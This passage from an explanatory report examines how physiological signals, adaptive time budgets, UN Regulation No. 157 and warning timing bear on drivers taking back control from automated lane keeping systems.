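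The study used a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly a chain of variables is connected, to find out why such signals might be related to takeovers. None of the signals had a significant direct link with takeover time or quality. They were connected only through workload and trust in the automation, both of which drivers rated in questionnaires. The study didn't build a model to predict new takeovers, so it reports no prediction accuracy.

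These indirect links are very weak. Eye behaviour had the strongest one with takeover time. A rise of one standard deviation in eye activity went with a rise of 0.08 in workload and 0.29 in trust, and one standard deviation more of workload or trust went with takeovers that were slower by 0.202 and 0.137 standard deviations. The total effect is

0.08 × 0.202 + 0.29 × 0.137 ≈ 0.056

This would amount to 0.07 s if takeover times varied as much as in Delft, where the standard deviation was roughly 1.3 s. Heart activity, breathing and skin response had effects on takeover time about a third as large.

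This seems to contradict the AAA Foundation's result, in which skin response was the best predictor. The window may explain part of the difference, since a two-minute average hides any change in the last few seconds. Differences between people may explain more, since Wang and colleagues found that who the driver was affected skin response more than any other variable in their model. A single reading would be hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that person, which is probably why the AAA Foundation sees great potential in models that learn from an individual driver.

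Wang and colleagues found that workload was related to takeover time but not to takeover quality. One might expect the reverse from the Delft study by Liang and colleagues, in which spare capacity improved predictions of steering and braking. Both teams handed out their questionnaires after the takeover, but Liang and colleagues asked drivers about the takeover itself, while Wang and colleagues asked them to rate the time before it. Load from a task that the driver has already dropped may matter little for the manoeuvre. It is also possible that much of the Delft link with quality reflects hindsight, because drivers' ratings may have been influenced by how the takeover went.

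Wang and colleagues cite two earlier models that predicted takeovers from such signals. One, by Du and colleagues, used heart rate, skin response and eye movements. The other, by Zhu and colleagues, used eye and head movements and brain activity. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models work by estimating the driver's state of mind, and suggest that adding information about traffic, which a car already has, would improve them.

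### The adaptive time budget

Liang and colleagues propose that the car set the time budget by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a takeover buffer, which leaves time for the manoeuvre and some comfort afterwards. The buffer is 6.35 s if the predicted takeover time is 3 s or less, and 5.30 s if it is longer.

They derived these values from how much drivers said they would lengthen or shorten the 7 s budget. A driver who took over in 2 s and wanted 1.35 s more would have preferred a budget of 8.35 s, which leaves a buffer of 6.35 s. The researchers also fitted a straight line to the preferred budgets, 0.86 times the median takeover time plus 6.14 s, which gives different budgets from the rule.

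| Predicted takeover time | Budget under the rule | Budget on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 8.35 s | 7.86 s |
| 3.0 s | 9.35 s | 8.72 s |
| 3.1 s | 8.40 s | 8.81 s |
| 4.0 s | 9.30 s | 9.58 s |
| 5.0 s | 10.30 s | 10.44 s |

The rule gives a driver predicted to take 3.1 s almost a second less than one predicted to take 3.0 s, and only drivers with a predicted time above 4.05 s get more than the 3.0 s driver. The line avoids this jump and would be the safer choice.

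The other argument for the rule is that drivers with buffers of about 5 to 6 s had the best takeovers. They were the most satisfied and the least worried about a crash, and they steered more gently than drivers with short buffers. But every driver had a budget of 7 s, so the buffer was 7 s minus the driver's takeover time, and a buffer of 5 to 6 s means that the driver took over within about 1 to 2 s. The quickest drivers therefore did best, perhaps because they were more skilled or had an empty road. This doesn't show that a driver who needs 4 s to take over would do equally well with a budget of 9 or 10 s.

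Liang and colleagues conclude that the benefit levels off beyond 5 s, but their data on long buffers are also limited by the fixed budget, which meant no driver could have a buffer of more than 7 s. Braking kept getting gentler as the buffer grew, and even drivers with the longest buffers tended to want more time. The comfort buffer, the part left after the evasive action, had a significant effect only on maximum braking, not on satisfaction or perceived risk. Li and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, tested margins of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s after the takeover, and drivers liked 4 s best.

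Liang and colleagues tested the rule by comparing its budgets with the ones drivers said they preferred, but no driver experienced an adaptive budget. The rule's average error was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 s budget. Since drivers generally wanted more than 7 s, a fixed budget of 9 s would probably also have had a smaller error. The test seems to have used takeover times measured in the simulator, which a car would not have in advance, and the researchers took the buffer values from the same takeovers.

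With present predictions, an adaptive budget would vary little, and the fixed part of the rule would determine nearly all of it. If takeover times have a standard deviation of 1.3 s and a model explains 13% of their variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 s (√0.13 × 1.3). Apart from the jump at 3 s, most drivers would get a budget within half a second of the average.

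### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

The law requires much less than an estimate of spare capacity. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on motorways and similar roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four supplements to this version, the latest from 2025. They deal with matters such as lane changes and data recording, so the rules on the driver still apply.

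The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also check that the driver is in a suitable position and available to take over. A driver counts as available if they have met at least two criteria in the last 30 s. The regulation's examples are using a control that only the driver can reach, blinking, eye closure, and deliberate head or body movements. If the driver meets fewer than two, the car gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 s, it issues a takeover request.

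A driver reading a magazine passes this test by blinking and turning a page, and so does one absorbed in Tetris or a difficult phone call. The criteria establish that a driver is present and awake, but a driver with no attention to spare can meet all of them. They can also be slow to detect sleep. Someone who falls asleep just after meeting them could go undetected for 30 s and sleep through the 15 s warning. The car would then issue its request and wait at least 10 s more before starting to stop, at least 55 s after the driver fell asleep. The regulation can tolerate this delay because the system keeps driving throughout.

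The regulation requires the system to check the driver's attention only when they take the steering wheel in response to the request. The system may then switch off only if it confirms that the driver is attentive, meaning that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head mainly towards the driving task. Because this tests where the driver is looking, the Leeds drivers who steered poorly during a listening task while watching a marker on the path ahead would probably have passed. The car must also suspend any other activity on its own screens as soon as it issues the request, but it has no control over a phone in the driver's hand, and most of the phone players in the Department for Transport experiment did not fully stop their game.

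The regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe transition without defining it for each driver. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before the event if nobody responded. If the car is travelling at 120 km/h, waits 10 s and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally allows for this stop, it covers 333 m while waiting and 139 m while braking. The request therefore has to come at least 472 m ahead, which is a time budget of about 14 s. The adaptive rule would give almost every driver less time than that. For an unplanned event, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, so it can't delay the request for a driver it estimates will respond quickly.

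Under this regulation, an estimate of spare capacity could therefore do little to change when the request is made, except to make planned requests even earlier. It might be more useful for deciding what else the car does. The regulation allows the system to slow the car during the transition, which would reduce the demand on a driver who seems to have little spare capacity.

A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect alongside these rules in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed supplement to Regulation No. 157 that would exempt lane keeping systems approved under the new regulation, No. 185. The new regulation relies more on the manufacturer's own safety case and less on pass-or-fail tests,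 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This may leave more room for measures of the driver's state.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to tighten the test for whether a driver is "suitably engaged". Their October 2026 proposals, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require the driver to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. They would also let the driver look at several areas relevant to driving instead of only one. If the driver were not engaged when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state. Requiring a response would test what the driver does after the request, which probably shows more about their capacity than where they are looking.

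### Warnings that come too late or too early

If a car overestimates a driver's capacity, it may give the driver too little time to take over. Feldhütter and colleagues, whom Liang and colleagues cite, found that tired drivers given 5 s braked harder, chose worse paths and ran a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. But Jin and colleagues found that dense traffic made drivers brake and accelerate more abruptly even with 7 or 10 s to take over.

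The Delft experiment can't show how little time is too little, because Liang and colleagues report that nobody crashed. That is surprising, since the slowest takeovers would have come too late to avoid the crashed vehicles at full speed. Those drivers may have slowed the car with inputs too small to count as a takeover.

The takeover buffer absorbs most prediction errors. The Delft predictions typically missed by about 1.2 s, far less than a buffer of 5.30 s. The danger is the rare driver who is many seconds slower than predicted, such as the magazine reader in the Department for Transport experiment who took 24.40 s. An automatic stop protects such drivers better than a slightly longer time budget.

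If a car underestimates a driver's spare capacity, it warns the driver earlier than necessary. One unnecessary warning does little harm, but drivers may come to treat early requests as false alarms and attend to them less. They may also use the extra time for something else. In a 2025 experiment on two-stage warnings by Zhang, Zhang and others (not the team behind the meta-analysis), drivers preferred 7 s between the warnings. With 9 s, they attended more to their non-driving task.

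Even a fairly good model would give many unnecessary early warnings, because few drivers need the extra time. Suppose 5 of every 100 takeovers involve a driver who needs it, and the model identifies 80% of these drivers but wrongly flags 20% of the others. It then gives early warnings to 4 drivers who need them and 19 who don't. A model that never flagged anyone would be right in 95% of takeovers without helping any driver, so accuracy means little unless we also know what share of the drivers who need extra time the model identifies.

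An advance notice to get ready, sent before the takeover request, would make such mistakes less serious. The October 2026 proposals would allow this by specifying that the notice does not start the handover. The car could send the notice to every driver when it expects a planned request, and use its estimate of the driver's state only to decide how insistent the notice should be.

The car can also help drivers find what they need to see. In a second AAA Foundation experiment, with only 12 participants, a red box flashed around the side mirror for 4 s during the takeover when another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot. Drivers with the flashing box were less likely to collide with that vehicle. The warning depended only on the other vehicle's position, so the car did not have to estimate the driver's spare capacity.
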